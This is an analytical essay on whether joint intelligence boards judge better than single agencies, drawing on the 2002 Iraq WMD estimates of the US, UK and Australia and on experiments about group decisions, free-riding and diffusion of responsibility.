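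Michael Goodman, the official historian of Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), argues in *The Joint Intelligence Committee* (Engelsberg Ideas) that the need for consensus can reduce a report to what every member will accept, which is often the blandest and vaguest version. He finds most of the committee's Cold War strategic assessments so equivocal that many different events would have fitted them. According to his *The Joint Intelligence Committee and Reading the Russian Mindset* (2021), the JIC reported in 1948 that the Soviet Union was planning something, but did not say what, how or when. Soon afterwards, the Soviets cut the transport links into Berlin.

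Vagueness also makes a committee's record look better, because a sufficiently vague assessment may never be proven wrong. In December 1951 the JIC reviewed its assessments of Communist intentions since January 1947. It counted 33 as correct or not yet proven incorrect, and only three as wrong.

It is hard to say how much of this vagueness comes from bargaining. An analyst working alone also has good reasons to hedge, because the evidence may be thin and a firm prediction can embarrass her. To separate the two causes, a researcher would need successive drafts of the same assessment and the probability each agency privately assigned. If the first draft gave odds and the agreed text didn't, negotiation would probably be the cause.

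### The Nicoll Report

In 1980 the British government assigned Douglas Nicoll, a veteran of the intelligence community, to study how well that community had predicted and followed acts of foreign aggression. He examined seven cases in detail to learn why warnings had failed, and identified six traps for analysts, two of which bear closely on joint boards. Mirror-imaging is the assumption that an adversary will act as Britain would in the same situation. Perseveration is the tendency of early assessments to shape later ones even after contrary evidence arrives.

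Czechoslovakia in 1968, one of the failures that led to the study, shows both. In June, while Alexander Dubček's government was pursuing liberal reforms, a Warsaw Pact exercise brought more than 25,000 troops into the country. The JIC said that Soviet military intervention could not be "altogether excluded" but was unlikely. It had no direct intelligence on what the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, would do, and reasoned that the worldwide reaction would deter him. When new exercises massed troops around the border in late July, the committee thought they were part of a continuing war of nerves. The invasion began on 20 August, and a quarter of a million troops crossed the border within hours.

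The committee form probably didn't cause the mirror-imaging. One analyst can make that mistake alone. The Foreign Office reached the same conclusion as the JIC, so a government that had relied on the Foreign Office alone would have received the same bad advice.

A separate Ministry of Defence study is more awkward for defenders of the board. It concluded that the military evidence alone would have suggested more than an exercise, but that a judgement about Moscow's political intentions had softened this reading. If so, the system had the right warning sign but weakened it by combining it with a wrong political judgement. This conclusion calls for caution, because the ministry was assessing its own side of the evidence after the event, and a government that treated every unusual exercise as a coming invasion would have many false alarms.

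Committees could plausibly make perseveration worse. According to Goodman's 2021 talk, Nicoll thought that assessments made early in a crisis were unlikely to change even if later intelligence suggested they were wrong. Individuals cling to first impressions too, but a lone analyst can revise her view overnight, whereas a committee has to persuade several departments to reopen a text they have already agreed, and some of them may have made plans based on it. Showing that boards are slower to change their assessments would require comparing them with single agencies that followed the same crises.

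The JIC discussed Nicoll's report on 4 March 1982 and declared itself "alert to the lessons to be learnt". Within weeks Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, and the official review that followed criticised the committee for failing to warn of the invasion. The committee responded by making one person, a new deputy chief of the Assessments Staff, responsible for early warning. Engelsberg Ideas reports that the next year this official was instrumental in noticing that the Soviets had over-reacted to Able Archer, a NATO exercise.

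### Groups that ran an economy better than individuals

Good evidence also supports committees. Alan Blinder, an economist and former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, suspected from experience that committees were slow to act. To test this, Blinder and Morgan (2000), in *Are Two Heads Better Than One?*, had 100 Princeton students manage a simulated economy, alone and in groups of five. The students set the interest rate for 20 quarters, trying to keep unemployment at 5 per cent and inflation at 2 per cent. At a random point in the first ten quarters, a lasting shock pushed the economy off course, and the students had to recognise it amid random noise. They started each quarter with 100 points and lost one for every tenth of a percentage point by which they missed either target.

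Groups averaged 88.3 and individuals 85.3. Groups' first change of interest rate went in the wrong direction 9.5 per cent of the time, compared with 15.7 per cent for individuals. Groups weren't significantly slower, measured by how many quarters of data they waited for rather than by the clock. Requiring unanimity made little difference: unanimous groups averaged 88.6 and majority-rule groups 88.0. The experimenters saw one reason for this in a similar game, in which students guessed the colour mix of balls in an urn. Once three or four students agreed, the others almost always went along at once. An agency head backed by a minister might not give way so easily.

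Other experiments have replicated this result. In *Leadership in Groups*, Blinder and Morgan (2008) had 252 Berkeley students play the economy game. Groups scored 86.6, compared with 81.1 for individuals. Making each group's best solo player its leader, with double pay and a casting vote, did not improve performance. In *Committees versus individuals*, Lombardelli, Proudman and Talbot (2005) also found that committees of five did better than individuals in an experiment at the London School of Economics. Majority voting explained part of the gain, and members also benefited from sharing information and seeing how the others voted.

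The comparison with the best single assessor is much closer than these averages suggest. In the Berkeley sessions with a leader, the student who became leader had outscored the others by an average of 10.8 points in the opening solo rounds. Students averaged 77.4 in those rounds, so the future leaders scored roughly 86, about the same as the groups. Luck had inflated some of the leaders' scores, but they had also had less practice at that point than the groups had later.

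The economy game also left out most of what makes a joint board difficult. Everyone saw the same figures and earned the same reward for success. Nobody held a private fact, and two departments can't read an interest rate of 6 per cent differently, as they can a sentence. The game therefore tested how well people judge shared evidence together. They did well, as did the groups of students who had read every candidate's full profile. The case for a joint board rests on its members knowing different things, and discussion did worst under those conditions.

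## The 2002 estimates on Iraq under three committee designs

In the autumn of 2002 the United States, Britain and Australia wanted to know whether Iraq had nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Their agencies worked from overlapping evidence, much of it shared, but each government had a different process for reaching a judgement. The Americans wrote one coordinated National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), which included dissents. Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC) issued agreed assessments. Australia had two assessment agencies, the Office of National Assessments (ONA), which served the prime minister, and the Defence Intelligence Organisation (DIO). They mostly reported separately.

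All three countries joined the invasion of March 2003. Afterwards the Iraq Survey Group, a team of more than a thousand people from the three countries, searched for the weapons. The search was an unusually clear test of intelligence estimates. According to the US WMD Commission's *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of a report for President George W. Bush, the team found no evidence that Iraq had tried to revive its nuclear programme after 1991. It also found no stocks of biological agent, no mobile factories for making it, and no substantial stock of chemical weapons.

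### What each country judged

| Weapons | US estimate, October 2002 | British dossier, September 2002 | ONA, from 13 September 2002 | DIO, October to December 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Programme under way again; a weapon probably within the decade | A weapon possible in one to two years, given enough fissile material | No reason to believe Iraq had given up its ambition | No weapon; at worst, a crude one by 2006–2008 |
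| Chemical | Production renewed; probably a stockpile of up to 500 tonnes | Weapons from old stocks and recent production | "Highly likely" to have weapons | Probably a limited stockpile; no known production |
| Biological | Weapons and mobile factories | Weapons from old stocks and recent production | "Highly likely" to have weapons | Agents retained; no specific evidence of new production |

The British column describes the paper that the government published in the JIC's name on 24 September 2002. It does not cover the committee's secret assessments, which contained clearer warnings that the evidence was weak. The Australian columns rest on extracts in Parliament of Australia's *The Assessments of the Australian Intelligence Community*, which the agencies themselves supplied after the invasion. DIO's extracts came from 14 reports, but it wrote 189 between September 2002 and March 2003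 alone, so the selection may make its record look better than it was. ONA also supplied its own extracts, yet they make it look much worse than DIO.

All three countries worked fast. Congress requested the American estimate in September 2002, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*, and the classified text was ready by 1 October. The later estimate on terrorist threats to the US homeland took far longer. In London, drafters were still adding new intelligence to the dossier less than three weeks before publication. The Australian agencies had no single deadline, but ONA's language changed sharply between 12 and 13 September.

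The WMD Commission thought time pressure might have hampered the usual review of the NIE. But haste can't explain the mistake the commission considered most important, because the American agencies had been arguing about it for a year and a half.

### The aluminium tubes

In March 2001 the US agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminium alloy tubes. Iraq could have used them as rotors in gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas to enrich it for a bomb, or as the bodies of small artillery rockets. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) believed the tubes were for centrifuges. The Department of Energy, the government's main source of nuclear expertise, thought they were poorly suited to centrifuges and more likely to be for rockets. The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) agreed with the Department of Energy.

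The Department of Energy had good technical reasons. With tubes of this size, Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 centrifuges to make one bomb a year, and it was ordering enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000. The department pointed out that no country seeking a bomb had ever run so many. The agencies that thought the tubes were for centrifuges found the price, up to $17.50 a tube, suspiciously high, but an American manufacturer quoted the department $19.27 for a tube made to less exacting standards.

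On the rocket question, the CIA relied on the National Ground Intelligence Center, the US Army's specialists in conventional weapons. The centre judged the tubes a poor choice for rockets, which made CIA analysts more confident that they were for centrifuges. But the centre was wrong about facts it could have checked. Iraq already used tubes of the same alloy and exactly the same dimensions in an 81-millimetre rocket, and had declared this to international inspectors in 1996. The Department of Energy had circulated those dimensions in August 2001. The centre's two main rocket analysts later said they had never received the department's paper.

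This resembles the hidden-profile experiments, except that here the missing fact was in writing and the agencies had over a year to find it. In early September 2002 a CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had probably copied. The agency refused, saying it had already judged the tubes to be for centrifuges.

At the coordination meeting for the NIE, the agencies responsible for intercepted communications and satellite imagery sided with the CIA and DIA, while the Department of Energy and INR dissented, a split of four to two. On the broader question, the Department of Energy joined the majority in concluding that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, because it found other purchases, the regrouping of nuclear scientists and reports about uranium persuasive. Only INR dissented, judging that the evidence showed at most a limited effort. The result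 looked like five agencies against one, even though two of the six had rejected the evidence the other four found most compelling.

The agencies all agreed that the tubes *could* be used in centrifuges, and the CIA mentioned this when it told senior policymakers about the dispute. Capability was again the easiest point for the agencies to agree on. According to the WMD Commission, this agreement led many CIA and DIA analysts to treat the tubes as evidence that the programme had restarted, although the agreement did not cover what Iraq intended to do with them.

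The American record doesn't clearly favour a single assessor. If the government had relied on the CIA, the most obvious choice, it would have received the same wrong answer. The Department of Energy alone would have been right about the tubes but wrong about the nuclear programme. INR alone would have come closest to the truth, but the government had little reason in 2002 to prefer it over the much larger CIA. Officials couldn't have just deferred to the experts either, because the recognised specialists on rockets and on nuclear technology disagreed. The board's main judgement was no better than the CIA's, but its dissents recorded a more accurate one.

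### What happened to the American dissents

The classified NIE printed INR's objections in separate boxes, and INR's view of the nuclear programme also appeared in the summary for the president. The US Air Force's intelligence director recorded another dissent. Most agencies thought Iraq was developing drones mainly to deliver chemical or biological agents, but he thought their small size suggested they were for reconnaissance.

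In early October the CIA published an unclassified version. Parliament of Australia's *The Accuracy of the Assessments* compares that version's key judgements with those the White House released in July 2003. The CIA had left out the dissents by INR and the Air Force, a table of confidence levels, and an admission that the agencies lacked specific information on many aspects of Iraq's programmes. It had also cut phrases such as "we judge", so opinions read as statements of fact. The Australian parliamentary committee thought that none of the omitted passages would have endangered national security.

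Priest (2004), in *Report Says CIA Distorted Iraq Data*, reported that the US Senate's intelligence committee had similarly concluded that the public paper exaggerated and distorted evidence the CIA had given Congress days earlier. John McLaughlin, then acting director of central intelligence, conceded in July 2004 that even the NIE's key judgements lacked adequate qualifications.

Recorded dissent therefore informed readers with access to the classified text, but voters saw what looked like a unanimous estimate. The agencies of Australia, a close ally, did not receive the full NIE until 22 January 2003, nearly four months after its completion. They told the parliamentary committee that they had not known until then about the American doubts over reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa. But ONA's liaison officer in Washington said that ONA was well aware of how strongly INR held its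 views.

### British specialists and the report they didn't see

The JIC handled the tubes better than the American majority did. It judged that Iraq could use them in a centrifuge after some modification, but noted that no definitive intelligence linked them to a nuclear programme. This hedge accurately described what the members knew, whereas committees often hedge to secure agreement.

The British procedure hid a serious disagreement about chemical weapons. Brian Jones headed a branch of scientific analysts in the Defence Intelligence Staff (DIS). The branch's chemical weapons expert worried that parts of the draft dossier misrepresented his assessment, and he "could not point to any solid evidence" that Iraq was producing chemical weapons. The specialists also objected that only a single second-hand source supported the claim that Iraq could deploy some weapons within 45 minutes. The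 draft described one chemical plant as a particular concern, but a weapons inspector who had visited it objected that its purposes were legitimate.

On 19 September, five days before publication, DIS officers put their objections in a three-page letter to the JIC's drafting staff. They were told that a new intelligence report had answered their doubts but was too sensitive to show them. Lord Butler's 2004 review examined the episode, and the UK government's official response, *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2005), includes his conclusions. He concluded that withholding the report had been wrong, and that senior managers in the DIS and the Secret Intelligence Service (SIS, also called MI6) should have arranged for the specialists to see it instead of judging its significance themselves.

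A JIC member speaks for a whole organisation, so the other members may never find out that its specialists disagree with their representative. INR and the Department of Energy could put their objections into the NIE because they took part in the coordination themselves, whereas Jones's analysts depended on managers who had accepted a report the analysts hadn't seen. Printing dissents by JIC members would not have solved this unless those managers had chosen to pass on the analysts' objections.

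Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee later called the government's failure to acknowledge the written dissent "unhelpful and potentially misleading".

Other changes came from outside the intelligence agencies. On 17 September Alastair Campbell, Prime Minister Tony Blair's press secretary, suggested 16 changes to the dossier, most of which would have strengthened its wording. He pointed out, for example, that the word "may" weakened the summary's claim about 45 minutes. John Scarlett, the JIC's chairman, replied that the language had been tightened and accepted many of the other suggestions. Campbell told a later inquiry that he hadn't seen any of the intelligence assessments when he made his suggestions.

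The Intelligence and Security Committee still concluded that nobody had compromised the JIC's independence, while the Parliament of Australia committee saw considerable pressure in the same exchanges. Both readings are possible. Scarlett insisted he had never felt under pressure, but an official can find a change acceptable partly because of who proposed it.

Butler said the dossier's failure to make the JIC's warnings about the evidence clear enough was a serious weakness. He also thought it was a mistake to publish the document in the committee's name, because this led people to rely on the intelligence more than they should have. Readers could reasonably assume that a JIC text had survived challenge by every relevant expert. The Iraq Inquiry, chaired by Sir John Chilcot, also found in 2016 that the government had presented its judgements with more certainty than the intelligence justified.

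### How much more sceptical the Australian defence agency was

The two Australian agencies largely agreed until mid-September 2002. In July their joint assessment described small suspected stocks of chemical agents and called the evidence on uranium enrichment "patchy and inconclusive". On 12 September ONA still reported no firm evidence of new chemical or biological production. The next day it judged Iraq "highly likely" to have both kinds of weapon. By 31 January 2003 it had concluded that Saddam Hussein "must have WMD" (weapons of mass destruction).

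DIO changed its assessment much less. It reported in December that it knew of no chemical weapons production, and of no biological weapons production since 1991. Less than two weeks before the invasion, it added that nobody had yet found evidence confirming that Iraq had mobile biological factories. The parliamentary committee concluded that DIO's assessments after September were the most accurate, and that even the cautious Australian assessments had arguably overstated how many weapons existed.

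DIO was more sceptical than ONA, but the difference is hard to quantify because neither agency gave probabilities in the published extracts. They hardly differed on how soon Iraq might build a nuclear weapon. In early September ONA thought Iraq might build one in four to six years, or between 2006 and 2008. DIO gave the same dates in October, but as a worst case that assumed Iraq had started making fissile material after inspectors left in 1998.

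ONA and DIO differed most over whether Iraq was making and hiding chemical and biological weapons. ONA treated signs of concealment as proof that Iraq had weapons to hide, while DIO kept distinguishing what Iraq could do from what the evidence showed it had done. But DIO also made mistakes. In October it judged that Iraq retained biological agents, probably including anthrax and botulinum toxin. It also called the British dossier accurate.

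The committee found that the two agencies had seen the same intelligence, so their assessments must have differed because they read it differently. The number of new reports increased tenfold in the months before the war. Partner agencies abroad supplied 97 per cent of them, and only 22 per cent came from sources that the agencies described as tested. ONA appears to have trusted the growing volume of reports more than DIO did. In February 2003 it treated a speech by Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, as confirmation that Iraq had the weapons, although the intelligence in the speech came from the American system, already one of ONA's main suppliers. DIO told the committee that it had known of tensions in Washington and had wanted its advice to allow for bias in foreign material.

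ONA's tone changed on 13 September in a document that ministers later used in speeches. *The Accuracy of Intelligence on Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), by the Parliamentary Joint Committee on ASIO, ASIS and DSD, reports that the Department of Foreign Affairs requested the document. It presented the views of "Australian intelligence agencies" without the coordination that is supposed to justify a common name. DIO noted that the contributing agencies had not formally cleared the final text. If DIO had been able to delay the text until it agreed, the result might have been closer to the cautious joint assessment of July.

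The government then commissioned Philip Flood, a former head of ONA, to examine the agencies. *An inflection point for Australian intelligence* (Taylor, 2023) summarises his findings. Flood agreed that DIO had been more cautious about weapons stockpiles, but he did not recommend keeping the agencies further apart. No formal "national assessment", with an agreed judgement and explicit dissents, had been produced, and he thought one might have helped. His suggestion was close to the American procedure, which had just failed in Washington.

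His proposal makes more sense as a way of forcing the two agencies to confront their differences. Because they reported separately, a careful minister could see that one agency had become much more certain than the other, but a minister who read only ONA's papers could not. The parliamentary committee could not establish whether anyone in government had questioned ONA's obvious change.

### Shared sources and political pressure

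The three countries are a poor natural experiment because their mistakes were not independent. American analysts got nearly all their information on Iraq's supposed mobile biological factories from one Iraqi source, codenamed Curveball, who had made it up. ONA's views on such factories followed those of the CIA and British intelligence, so his inventions probably influenced judgements in more than one country. Because the allies' errors were so highly correlated, their agreement was weak evidence that they were right.

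Many of the mistakes happened before any committee met. According to the WMD Commission, the DIA failed to vet Curveball, and CIA analysts relied on him too heavily because his story fitted what they already believed. In a separate case, the DIA circulated reports from another source. After officials discovered that the source was a fabricator, the DIA didn't make sure that other agencies stopped using the reports, which ended up in the NIE. Better coordination might have caught this if someone had asked where each claim came from.

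The analysts also shared the experience of discovering, after the 1991 Gulf War, that Iraq's nuclear programme was much more advanced than they had thought, and they didn't want to underestimate it again. The commission considered it reasonable to start by assuming that Iraq still had hidden weapons. But analysts became so sure of this that they took contrary evidence as a sign of Iraqi deception. The Army's rocket specialists, for example, dismissed Iraq's true explanation of the tubes as a poor cover story. Butler saw something similar in Britain, where assessments tended to over-react to earlier errors, and worst-case estimates could lose their caveats and become accepted wisdom.

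The Senate's intelligence committee mainly found that the NIE's conclusions overstated the underlying intelligence or had no support in it, and it blamed groupthink. The Los Angeles Times' *What other inquiries found* (2005) describes the groupthink finding as one about CIA analysts. That is easier to defend than a claim about the whole NIE board, whose members had been arguing over the tubes since 2001. In a 2004 review, the Kerr Group, a panel of former senior intelligence officials, criticised NIEs for adding little outside expertise.

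Political pressure is harder to assess. The Senate committee, the WMD Commission and Flood all reported no evidence that politicians had changed the analysts' judgements. But three Democratic senators argued that US officials had pressured analysts through public statements before the NIE and repeated requests to revise their work. The Australian parliamentary committee suspected that at least one change at ONA might have been an unconscious response to "policy running strong". Inquiries can establish whether anyone ordered a change to a text far more easily than whether an analyst guessed what ministers wanted to hear. This affects the comparison because ONA worked for the prime minister and ministers used its text in speeches, while DIO wrote mainly for the military. DIO may have been cautious more because of who its readers were than because it reported separately.

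Three countries with this much overlap are not enough to rank the procedures by accuracy, but the comparison does show how each system handled doubts. In the United States, officials with access could read who disagreed and why, but the CIA removed the dissents from the public version. In Britain, the specialists' doubts did not reach the committee. In Australia, the disagreement reached the government as two sets of papers that nobody had to reconcile.

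### Who answered for the mistakes

All three countries questioned their intelligence officials at length, and some inquiries traced particular errors to individual organisations. The WMD Commission agreed with the Senate committee that the Army's rocket specialists had committed a "serious lapse", and it criticised the CIA and DIA by name. Recorded dissent made this easier, because the commission could see each agency's position.

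George Tenet, who led the CIA and the wider intelligence community when the NIE came out, announced his resignation in June 2004, citing personal reasons. President Bush awarded him the Presidential Medal of Freedom that December.

In Britain, Butler had said at the outset that he would examine institutions and processes, not individuals. When a journalist asked him who was to blame, he answered that there was "no single individual to blame. This was a collective operation". In *What the Butler Committee Saw*, the former diplomat Brian Barder (2004) summed up the result by saying that everyone was to blame but nobody was blamed. Butler made one exception, in Scarlett's favour, recommending that he still take up his new post as head of SIS. Blair accepted personal responsibility for what had gone wrong and stayed in office.

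Brian Jones objected to calling the mistakes collective, and the events of September 2002 support him. His branch had warned in writing about specific claims before publication, and identifiable managers had decided that his specialists did not need to see the report that supposedly answered their concerns. Calling this a collective failure treats the people who objected the same as those who overruled them.

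Butler's view that no individual was responsible for the dossier as a whole also has some merit, because the faults had several causes, including poor checking of sources at SIS, the withheld report, and the loss of caveats in drafting. But an inquiry that reaches this conclusion should still say who made each decision, including who kept a report from the experts.

Several members of the JIC outranked Scarlett, including the heads of the intelligence agencies. Barder passed on a former member's question about why none of them stepped in when Scarlett worked so closely with the prime minister's staff. Butler did not comment on this in his report.

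The clearest penalties in Britain fell on people outside the intelligence agencies. The BBC's chairman and director-general lost their jobs over a broadcast alleging that the government had exaggerated the dossier. David Kelly, a government weapons expert, killed himself after he became publicly known as the source of the story. The inquiry into his death, under Lord Hutton, revealed the DIS specialists' written objections about a year after they had sent them. Without the inquiry, an outsider reading the JIC's agreed text could not have known about the objections.

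Australia's separate reports made ONA's error unusually easy to locate, since the parliamentary committee could date ONA's change of tone to a single day. Yet no one was dismissed as a result of the Australian inquiries' findings, and ONA came out of the Flood inquiry with more staff, more money and a larger role in coordinating the other agencies, according to Taylor. There were reasonable grounds for the expansion, because a government that thinks an agency performed badly may conclude that it needs more analysts. Andrew Wilkie, a senior ONA analyst, did resign, and the World Socialist Web Site (2003) reports that he gave evidence to a parliamentary committee in London in June 2003.

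ONA's case is a problem for critics who blame committees for the lack of consequences, because ONA had written its assessments alone and everyone could see that they were its own. All three governments had used the intelligence to argue for war, so they had a reason not to punish the people who had supplied it, whichever procedure those people had followed.

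## How sharing a judgement can weaken individual responsibility

The inquiries into the Iraq estimates could not establish whether sharing the work had made anyone careless, because nobody knew how thoroughly each agency would have checked the evidence on its own. Experimenters can come closer to an answer by giving the same decision to people working alone and to people working in groups.

Critics who say that boards diffuse responsibility may have any of four losses in mind:

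- Less effort: a member checks less of the evidence because the others share the benefit of checking.
- Less candour: a member keeps a doubt to herself because she expects the text to go out anyway.
- Less blame: after a failure, observers blame each member less than they would have blamed a sole author.
- No one to question: a parliament or other forum can't find anyone with a duty to explain the judgement.

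Lost effort and lost candour make the estimate itself worse, while the loss of blame, or of anyone to question, weakens accountability.

### How much one member can change

A member is pivotal if her vote or action changes the outcome. On a board of three that decides by majority, she is pivotal only when the other two disagree. If each of them is right 70 per cent of the time, independently, they disagree 42 per cent of the time. On a board of nine, she is pivotal only when the other eight split evenly, which happens about 14 per cent of the time.

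On a board that needs everyone's agreement, one agency head can hold up a misleading sentence by refusing to sign, so she has as much power to stop a mistake as a sole assessor would. She has much less power to get her own view adopted. Under majority voting, sharing the judgement reduces her power to do either.

### Why a member might skip the checking

Suppose checking an estimate carefully takes 4 units of effort and adds 10 units, on the same scale, to the standing of whoever issues it. An assessor working alone gains 6 by checking, so she checks. On a board of five that shares its standing equally, a member who checks receives only 2 of the 10 units, which is less than the effort she put in, so she loses 2 by checking.

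| Situation | Her gain if she checks | Her gain if she doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 10 − 4 = 6 | 0 |
| On the board, the other four check | 10 − 4 = 6 | 8 |
| On the board, nobody else checks | 2 − 4 = −2 | 0 |

On the board of five, each member is 2 better off if she skips the check, whatever the others do. If all five therefore skip it, they gain nothing, although each would have gained 6 if everyone had checked. A board of two would still check, because each member would receive 5 from her own check at a cost of 4. Unequal shares wouldn't get all five members to check, because a member needs at least 40 per cent of the gain to cover her cost, and at most two members can have that much.

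The economist Bengt Holmström worked out the general theory in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), which studied groups whose members are tempted to free-ride, that is, to benefit from others' effort while saving their own. According to Border's *Moral hazard in teams*, the problem follows from two assumptions, that outsiders can observe only the team's total output and that the members' shares must add up to exactly that total.

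Holmström's solution is an outsider who can break the second assumption. For example, a minister could give each member 10 if the board's standing reached 50, and nothing if it fell short. A member who skipped her check would then save 4 and lose 10. The minister would have to let the remaining 40 go to waste, because if the members could still divide it, each would get 8 and she would again gain by skipping.

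This solution is fragile because it relies on one skipped check being certain to bring the total below 50. Events also depend on luck, so a careless board can turn out to be right. If nobody else is checking, a member has no reason to start. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, showed that such a contract doesn't generally produce the best level of effort when members dislike risk. He found that a "massacre" contract, which punishes all but one member after a poor result, can succeed in more cases than any other contract that divides the whole output among the team. But a government would struggle to justify sparing one agency head at random.

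Keeping the board small is more practical. *Diseconomies of Scale in Employment Contracts* (Rasmusen and Zenger, 1990) found that small teams can write more efficient incentive contracts than large ones when an employer sees only their joint output. A small board may not lose much accuracy, since extra members add little if their errors are correlated with the others'.

*Incentives, Team Production, Transaction Costs and the Optimal Contract* offers some evidence of the problem from a real workplace, a copper mine that paid bonuses to teams. Using the mine's payroll records, it attributes two-thirds of the bonus system's inefficiency to incentives and free riding within teams. This estimate doesn't isolate free riding, and it depends on a model of how the miners behaved. Analysts may also care about being right, a motive that a production bonus doesn't capture.

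### What bystanders do

The psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané published the classic experiment on shared responsibility in 1968. Students sat in separate rooms and talked over an intercom about their problems at college. They then heard a recording of what seemed to be another student having a seizure. Some believed they were the only listener, while others believed one or four more people could hear it.

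Of the students who thought they were alone with the victim, 85 per cent went for help before the seizure ended. The figure was 62 per cent for those who thought one other person was listening, and 31 per cent for those who thought four others were.

If bystanders decide independently, these figures imply that a victim has almost the same chance of getting help from a group as from one person who believes she is alone, though people often take them to mean that a victim is worse off in a crowd. The chance is 85 per cent with one person, 86 per cent with two people who each have a 62 per cent chance of helping, and 84 per cent with five people at 31 per cent each (1 − 0.69⁵).

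The same arithmetic applies to a board looking for mistakes. Five members who each catch 30 per cent of errors would together catch 83 per cent, slightly more than a single assessor who catches 80 per cent. Every member can therefore become much less careful without making the board worse, as long as they overlook different things.

Philpot and colleagues (2020) studied security-camera recordings of 219 public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten, and help was more likely when more people were present. These findings correct the popular idea that crowds stand and watch, but they contradict Darley and Latané less than they seem to, because Philpot and colleagues counted whether anybody helped, while the earlier experiment measured whether one particular person did.

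Neither study closely matches a board's situation. Bystanders in a street can see that a fight has started and whether anyone has stepped in. But a false claim in a draft looks like any other sentence, and each agency may assume that another has already checked it.

### Doing harm that others may do anyway

Sharing a judgement could also make people behave worse if they think their own restraint won't change anything. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, tested this by offering people money to let healthy laboratory mice be killed. Without the experiment, the laboratory would have killed all the mice, but participants learned this only afterwards.

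In one condition, 124 people, mainly students, each decided alone whether to take €10 and have one mouse killed, or take nothing and save it. Another 128 people made the same choice in groups of eight, with eight mice per group. All members chose at the same time, and if even one took the money, all eight mice died.

When people decided alone, 46.0 per cent took the money, compared with 58.6 per cent in groups. Every mouse in the group condition died, mostly because the rule required all eight members to refuse the money for the mice to live. If people in groups had chosen as people did alone, a group would still have saved its mice less than 1 per cent of the time (0.54⁸). The difference of 12.6 percentage points is a better measure of how much the group changed behaviour.

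Falk and colleagues also asked the group members how likely it was that the other seven had all refused, in which case their own choice would decide whether the mice lived. Those who thought this less likely took the money more often. The researchers explain this with a model in which someone deciding alone should refuse €10 if saving the mice is worth more than €10 to her. If she thinks there is only a 25 per cent chance that her refusal will save them, she should refuse only if their lives are worth more than €40 to her. Some people didn't reason this way, since 17.9 per cent of those who were certain that their choice made no difference still refused.

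The researchers repeated the experiment with a choice between keeping €10 and giving €15 to a charity for children with cancer. Among people deciding alone, 39.7 per cent kept the money. In groups of eight, where one selfish member was enough to cancel the group's €120 donation, 58.3 per cent kept it.

In a third version, 240 people chose one after another and could see what earlier members of their group had done. In the first round, once someone had cancelled the donation, about 95 per cent of those who followed also kept the money. While the donation was still intact, only about 32 per cent kept the money. That was a smaller share than among people deciding alone, though the group members were also protecting a larger donation. Being in a group did little harm as long as people could still hope their choice would matter.

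These results are most relevant to whether officials speak candidly. An official who expects ministers to publish a claim whatever she says resembles a participant who believes the mice will die anyway. The comparison is imperfect because participants were choosing whether to take money, not whether to speak. The decision rule also differs, since one careful member of a consensus board can block a bad text, while one student who refused the money could not save the mice. An American agency that can only record a dissent has less power to block the text, although its objection may still influence readers.

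### Colleagues who meet again

Members of real boards know one another and expect to work together for years, but this may not make them more careful. When Falk and colleagues ran a surprise second round of the charity experiment with the same groups of eight, the share of people who kept the money rose by another 12.5 percentage points, while it barely changed among people deciding alone. The group members had learned that someone had cancelled their donation, and they adjusted their choices. Unlike colleagues on a board, though, they couldn't discuss the problem or single out the person responsible.

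In the worked case, a member gives up 4 to check and gets 2 back, so checking is worthwhile for her if her reputation for careful work is worth more than 2. The prospect of future meetings can also make checking worthwhile. Suppose all five members check, and will stop for good if they catch anyone skipping. A member who skips gains 2 today but loses 6 at every later meeting. Checking is then worthwhile if there is at least a 25 per cent chance, each time, that the board will meet again.

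That calculation assumes the others can tell who skipped. Colleagues who go through a draft line by line will probably notice if someone hasn't read it, and they can embarrass that person, much as nuclear operators put pressure on one another over safety. They are less likely to notice that an agency failed to question one of its own secret sources, because only that agency can see the file.

Turnover weakens these incentives too. Bovens (2005) points out in *Public Accountability* that committee members often leave before their ideas take effect or prove mistaken, so an organisation's conduct can result from "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". An analyst on a two-year loan has little reason to worry about what the board will think of her in five years.

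Concern for reputation can also discourage candour, because an agency head may gain more respect within her agency by defending its position than by admitting that its evidence is weak. Agencies whose representatives expect to meet again next month can also trade favours by not challenging each other's weak claims. Working together for a long time could therefore make board members more diligent but less candid.

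Evidence from actual groups only modestly supports the carelessness argument. In Blinder and Morgan's experiments, students who ran a simulated economy in groups shared the same reward for success, and the groups still outperformed individuals. In the dispute over Iraq's aluminium tubes, the US Department of Energy did detailed technical work for an estimate it shared with several other agencies. The worst failure to check came from the Army's rocket specialists, who had the least reason to expect someone else to look up a rocket's dimensions. A more direct test would compare how many sources the same analysts check for their own agency's papers and for the board's.

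### Whom observers blame

In *Pivotality and responsibility attribution in sequential voting*, Bartling, Fischbacher and Schudy studied blame with a game in which three people voted in turn on whether to divide money equally or unequally between themselves and recipients who had no vote. The recipients could then punish individual voters by reducing their earnings. If the first two voters both chose the unequal split, the second vote decided the outcome and the third changed nothing.

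Bartling and colleagues found that recipients punished pivotal voters significantly more than other voters. Some voters seem to have anticipated this and voted strategically to leave the decisive vote to a later voter. For example, a first voter who wanted the unequal split could vote for the equal one and hope that the next two would outvote her, so that she would keep the money and still look generous.

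The main result may not be reliable. *An Experimental Study on Responsibility Attribution in Sequential Decision-Making*, a dissertation published in Hamburg in 2023, did not replicate it and found instead that punishment depended on how unkind each person's decision was. Anselm, Bhatia and colleagues (2022) found large differences between observers. Some attributed little or no responsibility to anyone, some focused on who was pivotal, and others looked at what each person had chosen. The patterns were similar for praise and blame. An experiment's average result may therefore depend on which kinds of observer take part.

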